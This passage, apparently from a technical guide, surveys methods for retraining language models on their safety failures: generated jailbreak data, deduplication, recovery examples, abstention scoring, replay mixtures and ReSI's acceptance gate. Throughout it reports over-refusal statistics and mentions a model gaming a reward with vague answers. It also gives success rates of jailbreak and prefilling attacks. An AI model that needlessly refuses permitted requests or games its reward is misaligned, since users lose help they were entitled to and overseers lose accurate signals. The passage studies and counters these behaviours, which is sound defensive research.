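Liu and colleagues stopped at six batches because further ones reduced attack success only slightly. They sampled 3,000 of the generated requests and used DPO to train three small models on them. For comparison, they trained the same models on 3,000 examples from each of three public safety datasets, on 3,000 simply reworded requests, and on combinations. These are the success rates of two families of attack, GPTFUZZ and ReNeLLM, when the public dataset was Anthropic-HH:

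| Training data | GPTFUZZ, Qwen2.5 | GPTFUZZ, Llama 3.1 | ReNeLLM, Qwen2.5 | ReNeLLM, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| IMAGINE alone | 90% | 4% | 92% | 78% |
| Anthropic-HH alone | 100% | 34% | 100% | 30% |
| Anthropic-HH + reworded | 94% | 34% | 100% | 46% |
| Anthropic-HH + IMAGINE | 10% | 6% | 82% | 14% |

Combining IMAGINE with Anthropic-HH almost stopped GPTFUZZ attacks on Qwen2.5 from succeeding, while adding reworded requests made hardly any difference. This is good evidence that variety can matter more than quantity. But ReNeLLM still succeeded against Qwen2.5 at least 82% of the time, whichever public dataset Liu and colleagues combined with IMAGINE. With one of the other datasets, simple rewording and IMAGINE both reduced ReNeLLM's success rate against Llama 3.1 to 10%.

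The method may work less well in practice than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues chose the weights using ReNeLLM and another of the attacks in the final comparison, so these attacks were not a fully independent test. They checked for side effects with the general-knowledge test MMLU, which doesn't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that describe unusual situations. The contrastive term also did nearly as well alone as with the other two. On Llama 3.1, ReNeLLM succeeded 82% of the time with the contrastive term alone and 78% of the time with all three. It is therefore less clear that keeping to the topic helps than that moving away from earlier batches does.

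IMAGINE's requests caused failures only 8% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Training on them still greatly improved some defences, so an input doesn't have to make the current model fail to be useful for training.

### Monitoring the dataset as it grows

Spreading examples widely is easier when something keeps track of what the dataset already contains. In *Data Advisor* (2024), a language model keeps a running summary of the generated data, identifies a subject that is missing or rare, and asks for the next examples to cover it. If the summary listed self-harm, violence and privacy, the model might ask for examples about cyberbullying. Three models trained on 9,000 general examples and 10,000 safety prompts generated this way gave safe answers to one set of harmful questions 10.1 percentage points more often than models trained on prompts generated without the summary. On a second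 set, the difference was 4.6 points.

Data Advisor looks for gaps in the data but doesn't test what the target model gets wrong. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that reads text in images, uses separate processes for gaps and errors. One adds examples of rare patterns, and the other adds variants of observed errors. The company would also benefit from using both, since otherwise it might produce 500 varied questions about household safety with only a handful about dangerous mixtures.

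*Data Advisor* measures variety by the share of eight-word sequences in a dataset that are distinct, which was 91.8% with the summary and under 42% without it. But replacing words with synonyms could raise that figure without adding new ideas. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts concepts instead, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. It keeps the features that appear more often in safety data than in general data, then repeatedly chooses the prompt that adds the most new ones per word. Dividing by the number of words prevents long prompts from being chosen just because they mention more things.

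Of the methods compared for selecting 1,200 training prompts from the same collection, this one led to the fewest unsafe answers on five of six tests. On one test of disguised requests, the unsafe rate was 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for random selection and 17.8% for choosing typical examples from K-means clusters, which mostly leaves out unusual prompts. But more variety isn't always better. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that low diversity in the sources of fine-tuning data increased the risk of harmful answers in a small Llama model, while high diversity increased it in a larger one.

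### Removing duplicates and invalid questions

Near-duplicates waste training and give some questions more weight than others. Gupta and colleagues remove them by word overlap, which for two questions with sets of words *A* and *B* is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

"Can I mix bleach with vinegar?" and "Can I mix bleach with water?" share five of their seven distinct words, an overlap of 0.71. A filter with a limit of 0.7 would delete one of them, although the first mixture is dangerous and the second is safe. Comparing embeddings, as ReverseGen does, could cause the same mistake. The staff should remove a near-duplicate only if it calls for the same answer as the question they keep. They should also compare the new questions with the held-out test. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* goes further and keeps the sources of its validation data out of every step of generation, so that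 no training example can be derived from a test example.

Invalid questions are more harmful, and ReverseGen can collect them just as SEA can. Its examples for the honesty experiment include a question that asks the model to substitute one cubic polynomial into another. The result contains *x*<sup>9</sup>, but all four answer choices are cubic. Li and colleagues had added "None" as a fifth option for such cases, and the target model gave five different answers in ten attempts. The model's uncertainty may come as much from the badly made question as from a gap in its knowledge.

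Forge uses a second model with search tools to check whether each new example has a valid question and answer, and whether it still tests the intended weakness. On four benchmarks, it accepted between 73% and 98% of the examples. Of the 25 it rejected after a proper check, nine failed only on validity, seven only on the intended weakness, and nine on both. The second check matters for the company as well, because a question about how to store bleach can be valid but teach the assistant nothing about mixtures.

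These acceptance rates reflect the checking model's judgment, not the true share of good examples. Li, Yu and colleagues had a professional safety reviewer read 200 of their generated harmless-but-alarming prompts, and 91% qualified. The other 9% were harmful or too innocent to provoke a refusal. The harmful ones are a serious problem because a training set meant to discourage needless refusals would then teach the model to help with something dangerous.

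A strict filter can also remove the questions that the model most needs. To obtain training examples, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, generated about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and asked the target model to refuse each one. For 19.9% of the requests, the model didn't produce an acceptable refusal on the first attempt. Discarding these requests may well have removed the hardest cases. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the share without an acceptable refusal to 0.2%. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that the fuller dataset produced a better model, but counting what a filter removes and reading a sample takes staff little effort.

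### How near the new questions should be

The distance that matters is the one to the point where the correct answer changes. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) presents CoAlign, formerly called CoDev, which finds that point by comparing a small local classifier, which learns a single concept from a few examples, with a global one that handles everything. GPT-3 writes new examples similar to those on which the two disagree, and a person labels them. Each label corrects whichever classifier was wrong, and the process stops when they no longer disagree. Because both can make the same mistake, CoAlign also sometimes samples examples on which they agree.

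GPT-3 stays within the concept when shown many examples and explores further when shown few. The company could train a small classifier to decide whether two products are dangerous together and compare its decisions with the assistant's answers. Khani and Ribeiro worked with models that give a single label, so the staff would first need a judge to label each of the assistant's answers "safe" or "dangerous".

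López-Ávila and colleagues tested training on examples from both sides of such a boundary. They wanted the model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same subjects. One version trained on refusals alone refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. They then wrote harmless counterparts of the harmful prompts, on the same subject but with a different intent, and added about 5,000 of them to the training data. Wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on 1,539 new harmless counterparts, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7% on the 1,539 matching harmful requests.

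That is 443 fewer mistakes on harmless requests and 64 more on harmful ones. This might be acceptable for a civics tutor, but a company whose assistant can tell people to produce toxic gas might reject it and would then have to add more dangerous examples or accept more needless warnings. López-Ávila and colleagues hadn't fully checked for near-duplicates between the training and test sources, so the improvement on really new questions may be smaller.

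Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a Llama model on 2,400 examples of different kinds. The figures are averages over several tests, and the harmless prompts were chosen to look alarming:

| Training examples | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
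| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

None of these experiments varied only the distance from known failures, so they don't show which distance works best. They do support writing most of the new questions with the same cause of failure but different products, phrasing and user situations, and pairing each dangerous mixture with a similar harmless one. Some questions should also be less similar to the known failures, since ordinary synthetic inputs produced most of ReverseGen's gain in safety, and IMAGINE's varied requests helped even though they rarely caused failures.

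The staff can find how far the weakness extends by testing the assistant on the generated questions before training on them. Suppose they generate 100 questions on each of three subjects, and the assistant fails 12 about new combinations of cleaning products, nine about pool chemicals and two about storing paint. As a control, they use the same generator to write 100 questions on subjects the assistant normally handles well, and it fails two. The weakness then seems to extend to pool chemicals but not to paint, so the targeted examples should cover pool chemicals and leave paint to the general data. An even split of dangerous and harmless questions is reasonable for the first round, and the failures and needless refusals on the held-out test will show which half needs to grow.

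## Choosing the answers to train on

The staff now have several hundred new questions, but they still need answers to train on. The same question can teach the assistant quite different things depending on the answer. Suppose a user asks whether they can put bleach on a window that still has glass cleaner on it:

| Answer in the training data | What many such answers would probably teach |
|---|---|
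| "I can't help with that." | Refuse questions about cleaners |
| "No, that would give off a toxic gas." | This pair of products is dangerous |
| "That cleaner contains ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas with bleach, so rinse the window thoroughly first." | Check the ingredients, then find a safe way to do the job |
| "I don't know what's in that cleaner. Keep bleach away from it until you've read the label." | Admit what you don't know and give advice that is safe either way |

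All of these are safe to follow. The third is the most useful if the assistant knows what the cleaner contains, and the fourth is better if it doesn't.

### Refusal and partial help

Flat refusals are easy to write, and they may be enough for requests that could only do harm. But training on refusals alone can cause over-refusal, as it did in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment. Flat refusals can also give less protection than they seem to. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training start its answers with a refusal phrase, the most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore do well on ordinary safety tests even if safety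 training has changed little more than the first few words of its answers.

The weakness is visible in the probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x*. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token (a word or part of one) and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is the rest, then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Training can bring the first factor close to zero and leave the second unchanged. The harmful answer then almost never appears in a normal test, but it can return if an attack or an unlucky random choice makes the model start with something other than its usual opening. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

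Ordinary training rarely corrects this. People don't write examples in which an answer starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Partial help means answering the safe part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The reward subtracts more for more severe unsafe content and gives credit for helping directly or indirectly, for example with a safer alternative. Compared with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, GPT-5 was safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but controlled experiments gave similar results, so the training method probably explains some of the improvement.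 *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move towards explanations and safer alternatives, while trying not to change which requests a model refuses. Including reasons in the answers may also affect how far a repair spreads, which needs separate testing.

The company's assistant should give partial help with a question such as "Which cleaners make gas when you mix them?" Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident. The assistant can name the products to keep apart and explain what to do if someone mixes them by mistake, without giving amounts or ways to produce more gas. The staff have to write that limit into the judge's rule.

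### Recovering from a bad start

Qi and colleagues addressed the weakness with recovery examples, which begin as a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They collected 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone, and otherwise they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before it. Only the refusal counted towards the training objective, so the model learned to refuse after a harmful opening without learning to write one.

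The researchers gave these examples a weight of 0.2 and ordinary instructions a weight of 0.8. The original model wrote the answers to the ordinary instructions, so that training on them would preserve its existing behaviour. These are the attack success rates before and after training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
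| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied random sampling (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training examples, so large gains there are unsurprising. On the third, which is less similar, the attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time. The baseline model had no extra training, so these figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from the bad openings and how much from more training on refusals.

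The model became only slightly less useful. A judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%, but this comparison doesn't measure needless refusals. The experiment used one small model from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

In the company's case, a bad start would usually be an honest mistake. For example, the assistant might begin explaining how to apply bleach over the glass cleaner before considering the ingredients. The staff can cut off one of the ten failed answers after a few words and write a correction that starts "Stop, don't combine these". As in the experiment, they should train only on the correction.

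### Who writes the answers

People can check each answer against a safety sheet and decide how much help is appropriate, but they are slow, and even experts disagree, as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers did. A stronger model is faster and cheaper, but the assistant will also learn its behavior, including any tendency to refuse too often.

Both can also introduce facts that the target model has never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that compared training on answers from a pre-trained model working from memory with training on answers from a version of it that could retrieve documents. Training on the retrieval-based answers made the resulting model less factual, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to the new facts in the documents.

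The assistant being retrained can also write the answers itself, with added instructions such as "check every ingredient and don't refuse if there is a safe way to do this". The staff then leave the instructions out of the training examples, so that the assistant learns to answer this way without them. These answers stay close to what the assistant has already learned, but it can't supply a fact it lacks, and its confident mistakes will enter the training data unless the judge catches them. The company could use the assistant's own answers for harmless questions and have people, or a stronger model with the safety sheet, write the answers about dangerous mixtures.

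### Missing facts and unused facts

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested four families of models on 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive detail. The models had to choose the right scientist and answer separate questions that tested whether they had the relevant facts about each one.

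Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and its settings, the model answered both separate questions correctly. It answered both wrongly in at most 5.5%. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%. They designed the questions to expose this kind of failure, so facts that a model knows but doesn't use may explain a smaller share of errors in ordinary use.

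The staff can run the same check by asking separately whether the glass cleaner contains ammonia and what happens when ammonia is mixed with bleach. If the assistant gets both right, the training answer should connect the two facts, as in the third row of the first table. If it doesn't know the ingredients, the staff have to choose between teaching it the ingredients and teaching it to admit that it doesn't know them.

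### The risk of teaching unfamiliar facts

Teaching a model new facts can make it worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. To measure which facts Google's PaLM 2-S could already recall, Gekhman and colleagues asked it each question many times with different example questions in the prompt. They called a fact "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer, and "highly known" if its most probable answer was right every time. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

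The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when performance on a separate development set peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned most of them, and when every training fact was unknown, its accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8%. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right worked better than training only on highly known facts and gave the best results overall, which supports choosing questions on which the assistant is inconsistent.

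Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied the same problem in a small model trained on invented biographies. As soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who were not in that data. When they fine-tuned it on new people, it lost much of its knowledge about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay reduced the eventual loss of knowledge and helped the model recover, but performance on the old people still fell sharply at first. A team that stops fine-tuning early could therefore do most of the damage to the model's existing knowledge while teaching it little.

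Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested why this happens. They taught a model which countries various invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representations.

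Gekhman and colleagues had suggested instead that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer. In their experiment, the training also harmed answers to kinds of question that were not in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues' results count against this as the main cause of forgetting, because the facts with random codes were just as unfamiliar. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether the model could still recall facts it had already learned, so it could still have become more likely to invent answers to questions it had never been able to answer.

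Failure-driven retraining is particularly prone to this kind of interference because it concentrates new examples in one weak region. New facts about cleaning products will be close in meaning to facts about other cleaning products that the assistant already gets right. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

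Ingredients also change, so the company would do better to give the assistant the current safety sheet when a user names a product. The training answers can then show it how to use the sheet and what to do when there isn't one.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions, got 61.8% of those right, and said "I don't know" to the rest. The model trained on the real answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, training on "I don't know" therefore reduced right answers from 43 to about 36 and wrong answers from 57 to about 22. Longer training reduced the accuracy of the model trained on the real answers to 38.8%, while the "I don't know" model's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%.

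ReverseGen's honesty experiment used a version of R-Tuning, an earlier method from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. It has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in the training set.
2. A program compares its answers with the correct ones and splits the questions into "certain" (right) and "uncertain" (wrong).
3. Each training example gives the correct answer, asks whether the model is sure of it, and ends with "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
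4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these examples.

Another version sorts the questions without correct answers, by how much ten attempts at each one vary, as in ReverseGen's experiment. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of attempts that give answer *j*, the model's uncertainty is

$$u=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

The uncertainty is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. The half of the questions with the highest uncertainty get "I am unsure". This cut-off is arbitrary, so an assistant that knew 90% of the answers would learn to doubt many of them.

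R-Tuning gave better results for larger models. The scores measure how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU subjects absent from training, it scored 77.4 after R-Tuning and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar subjects in another test, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.6 after R-Tuning, below the 78.1 it scored after ordinary fine-tuning.

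R-Tuning's main version still trains the model on correct answers it didn't know, so it could cause the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found. Training made only one pass through the data, which probably limited any damage. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" avoids the problem, but then the model doesn't learn the fact.

### When an answer is worth the risk

How sure an assistant should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, discuss a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the required confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

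$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The average score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering at 70% confidence then scores −0.2 on average, so it is better to abstain, while answering at 80% scores +0.2.

Ordinary right-or-wrong marking corresponds to *t* = 0. A wrong answer loses no points, so guessing always scores at least as well as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined use this marking. They propose stating *t* in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it. By the same rule, Gekhman and colleagues' exchange of about 7 right answers for 35 fewer wrong ones raises the score if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points.

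The company could set *t* at 0.5 for removing stains and 0.9 for mixing chemicals, where a wrong answer would lose 9 points. But "I don't know" isn't always worth zero. If someone has already mixed two unknown cleaners, the assistant needs to tell them to leave the room and get fresh air, even if it can't identify the gas. The training answer should give that advice and say that the assistant doesn't know what the gas is.

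*LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (Piché, Milios and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to each claim in a longer answer. A true claim earned 1 point and a false one lost ρ*/(1 − ρ*) points, where ρ* is a target accuracy that developers can adjust. The model wrote 16 answers to a prompt, split them into claims, and estimated how likely each claim was to be true by how well it agreed with the other answers. It then wrote new answers using the likely claims and repeated the process. The researchers added an abstaining answer with a score of 0, then trained the model on the highest-scoring answers, on pairs of good and bad answers, or by reinforcement learning.

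With Llama 2 7B writing biographies, different targets gave these results:

| Target accuracy | Abstained | Accurate claims | Claims per answer given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 4.5% | 65.7% | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 77.6% | 13.2 |
| 0.7 | 59.5% | 86.8% | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 77.5% | 85.0% | 5.2 |

Raising the target from 0.7 to 0.8 made the model abstain more without making its claims more accurate, because its estimates of its own accuracy were poor at that level. The model also raised its score by giving vague answers, such as "a battle in the Revolutionary War", which are less likely to be wrong than an exact date. When asked about 30 invented historical events, the version trained on the scored answers with DPO abstained only about a fifth of the time, while the version fine-tuned on the best answers always abstained.

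Reinforcement learning with such a penalty can also fail to teach a model which questions to decline. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested different penalties on a small model that got about 70% of its maths answers right. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model still answered 94% of new problems, partly because its accuracy had improved during training. When the penalty was about 9.4, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved eight times out of eight.

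Stating the required confidence in the prompt doesn't reliably solve this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A fixed penalty also trains the model for just one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses this with a method that lets users change the threshold after training.

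The company's assistant gives acceptable answers about 95% of the time even in its weak region. If the staff scored those answers as right or wrong, answering everything would score higher than declining everything unless the penalty for a mistake was over 19 points. A moderate penalty might therefore change very little, and a severe one might make the assistant decline questions it answers well. Training it on examples of when to abstain is a safer start. The staff could write questions about invented drain cleaners, answer them with "I don't know that product" and safe advice, and pair them with similar questions about real products that the assistant already answers correctly.

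## Retraining in rounds without damaging other behaviour

If the staff trained the assistant only on the new questions and answers until it got every one right, it would probably stop recommending dangerous mixtures, but it might also start refusing questions about laundry or lose facts about medicines. So they have to decide how to train, how many new examples to use, what to mix with them, and what result would justify replacing the current assistant. They should settle this acceptance rule before training, because it is tempting to relax a rule when a promising model just misses it.

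### The price of a repair

Suppose 200 of every 10,000 questions are about mixing cleaning products, and one round of retraining cuts the failure rate on them from 5% to 1%. Failures fall from ten to two. If the round also makes the assistant needlessly refuse another 1% of the other 9,800 questions, it adds 98 refusals, or about 12 for each failure removed.

The trade can still be right, because a refusal and a dangerous answer don't do equal harm. If *w* is the number of needless refusals that the company would accept to avoid one dangerous answer, the round is worthwhile when

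$$8w>98,\qquad\text{that is, when }w>12.25.$$

Most people would accept the model refusing 12 questions about stains to stop one person from breathing toxic gas. Many users won't follow the bad advice, though. If one dangerous answer in 50 leads to an injury, the model would refuse about 600 questions for each injury prevented, and the decision is harder. If the bad answers in the cluster led only to streaky windows, the extra refusals would clearly not be justified.

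It also matters which questions the assistant refuses. The staff should count a refusal to help someone who has already mixed two products as a dangerous failure. If all 98 refusals were among 300 questions about medicines, about a third of the people asking them would get no help, even though the overall refusal rate had risen by only one percentage point.

### What to mix with the new examples

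A round can combine new examples for the weak region with replayed examples from earlier safety training and general examples such as mathematics or everyday requests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automated the choice of proportions and found that the right ones depend on the model. The system starts from one unsafe answer, proposes hypotheses about what kinds of request cause it, and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each hypothesis. It then tries different mixtures and settings, aiming for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of at most 1% on capability tests, and as few needless refusals as possible.

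With Qwen 2.5 7B, the system reduced sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, from 68% to 42% on an outside test. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, barely changed. Llama 3.1 8B lost its existing abilities much more easily. The system had to devote 85% of Llama's training to general examples, and the failure rate fell by only a little over two points. With Qwen's settings, Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy dropped from 46% to 12%, so the company can't safely copy another team's training mixture.

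Training only on the worst failures also did badly. The researchers generated ten times as many requests as they needed, kept the tenth that produced the worst answers, and trained on corrected versions. On one of their three problems, attacks that combine several tricks, the model still failed 12.7% of the time on new kinds of request.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Across six orderings of the tasks, both models ended up easier to attack than before. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so LoRA alone doesn't protect safety.

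They then mixed 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 task examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. In one version, the models learned to reproduce the supplied answers. For Mistral, this left attack success an average of 51.1 points below the original model's, but refusals of harmless requests that look alarming rose by 53.4 points. In another version, the models learned to match the original model's scores for each possible next token. Attack success then fell by 5.4 points and these refusals rose by 5.1. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so a team that checked only those would not have noticed the increase in refusals.

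Matching the original model preserves its faults as well as its good behaviour. The staff could use this kind of replay for subjects the assistant already handles well, and train on supplied answers where it fails.

### Which safety examples prevent forgetting

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which safety examples best protect a model during ordinary training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 harmless instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Refusals of harmful requests gave the most protection, so their method, behaviour-aware sampling, chooses these and spreads them evenly over different kinds of harm. Without any safety examples, attacks on the resulting model succeeded about 58% of the time. With them, the success rates were:

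| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals spread over kinds of harm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most at around 150 examples. By 500, random selection produced most of the benefit, and needless refusals kept rising as the researchers added more examples. The main result, a 41% reduction in harmfulness, came from adding 100 examples to 20,000, which is 0.5% more data rather than the reported "0.05%".

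Llama 2 7B appears to have been the base version, without chat training, so it had little safety behaviour to forget. Llama 3 Instruct is a better test because it does have safety training. With 100 added examples, its average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.70 with the selected refusals and 0.83 with random ones, a smaller advantage than for Llama 2.

For the company, this suggests replaying a few hundred refusals about violence, self-harm and other subjects far from cleaning products, since the new examples already cover chemicals. Adding some harmless requests to the replay examples doesn't guarantee that the assistant will keep answering them. Almost a third of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay examples were harmless, and Mistral still refused far too often.

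### ReSI: finding the recipe by experiment

Because the best recipe is hard to predict, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built a system that tries several in each round. ReSI, or recursive safety improvement, works in three stages:

1. Three automated attack methods try to get harmful answers from the current model. They use training requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. GPT-4o scores the answers from 1 to 5, and ReSI keeps only the attacks that score 5, which means complete compliance.
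2. ReSI runs a small pilot for each combination of attack method and training method. Each pilot uses 512 successful attacks and at most 128 training updates, or eight cycles of reinforcement learning. If a pilot gains little but many more attacks are available, ReSI can repeat it with 2,048. The two recipes that most reduce attack success on 128 held-out requests go forward.
3. ReSI trains the model fully on each of these recipes, using all the successful attacks from the chosen method. If the result fails the acceptance test, ReSI revises the recipe, up to three times. The accepted model with the largest safety gain becomes the target of the next round.

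The revision depends on what went wrong. If safety improves too little, ReSI adds attacks from another method. If the model refuses too many harmless requests, ReSI adds a harmless counterpart for each harmful one. If the model gets worse at following instructions, ReSI sets the share of general examples in the data to 15% or 20%, or halves the learning rate or the number of updates. GPT-4o helps choose the revisions, but a separate program runs the training and applies the acceptance test.

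Each recipe sets the shares of new safety examples, replay and general examples:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}+\lambda_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_{\text{general}}=1.$$

Pilots use only new examples, so they show how well a method repairs failures but only partly show what it damages. The final recipes varied a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on 80% new and 20% general examples in its first two rounds, then 60% new, 20% replay and 20% general in its third. In Ministral's second round, 44% of the examples were replay. The recipes for Qwen3.6-27B list neither replay nor general examples. The harmless share of DeepSeek's safety examples also rose, from 19% in the first round to 65% in the third. The company could start with DeepSeek's last mixture, but only as a guess to test in pilots.

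### The three training methods

One of ReSI's training methods follows A3. It pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the right answer to each.

SInternal trains a model to judge its own answers. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models answer each request eight times, then kept the harmful requests that had received both safe and unsafe answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a critique and a verdict for one answer of each kind, and the models learned to reproduce these. The models were never trained to write safe answers, but attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 44.4% to 6.8% for the largest model, which also accepted slightly more harmless requests. When it was trained on verdicts alone, attack success was 22.4%. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter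 model resisted attacks better after training on critiques of its own answers than after training on critiques of another model's (13.6% attack success compared with 19.6%).

The remaining method, AlphaAlign, uses reinforcement learning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, had a model reason about whether a request was safe before answering it. They rewarded refusals of harmful requests, penalised refusals of harmless ones, and gave extra reward for unusually helpful answers to harmless requests. In ReSI's simpler version, the reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* is

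$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}S(x,y)&\text{if }x\text{ is harmful,}\\S(x,y)\times C(x,y)&\text{if }x\text{ is harmless.}\end{cases}$$

*S* is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if not, and *C* is 1 if the answer fully complies and 0 if it refuses any part of the request. If someone asks whether washing-up liquid can go in warm water, a refusal scores 0 and a correct "yes" scores 1. If someone asks how to make a toxic gas, a refusal and safe partial help both score 1. In the original AlphaAlign, only a refusal earns the full reward for a harmful request, so ReSI's version fits the company's approach better.

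Under the simpler reward, an answer that engages with a harmful request without the necessary precautions can still earn as much as a clear refusal. Such an answer can score 3, and ReSI's training counts scores from 1 to 3 as safe. A confident wrong answer to a harmless question can also earn the full reward, because *C* measures compliance, not correctness.

### The acceptance gate

ReSI accepts a new model *M*′ only if it has a lower attack success rate than the current model and also satisfies

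$$BC(M')\ge BC(M_0)-0.03\qquad\text{and}\qquad IF(M')\ge IF(M_0)-0.03.$$

*BC* is benign compliance, the share of harmless but alarming requests that the model fully answers. *IF* is the share of checkable instructions, such as a length limit, that it follows. *M*<sub>0</sub> is the model before the first round. Comparing every version with *M*<sub>0</sub> prevents losses from adding up across rounds. If each round could lose three points compared with the previous model, three rounds could lose nine.

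The standard gate uses only 50 harmless requests, so each one is worth two points. Suppose the original model answered all 50. A new model could then refuse one and pass, but would fail if it refused two. A model that refused 5% of such requests in general would still pass about 28% of the time:

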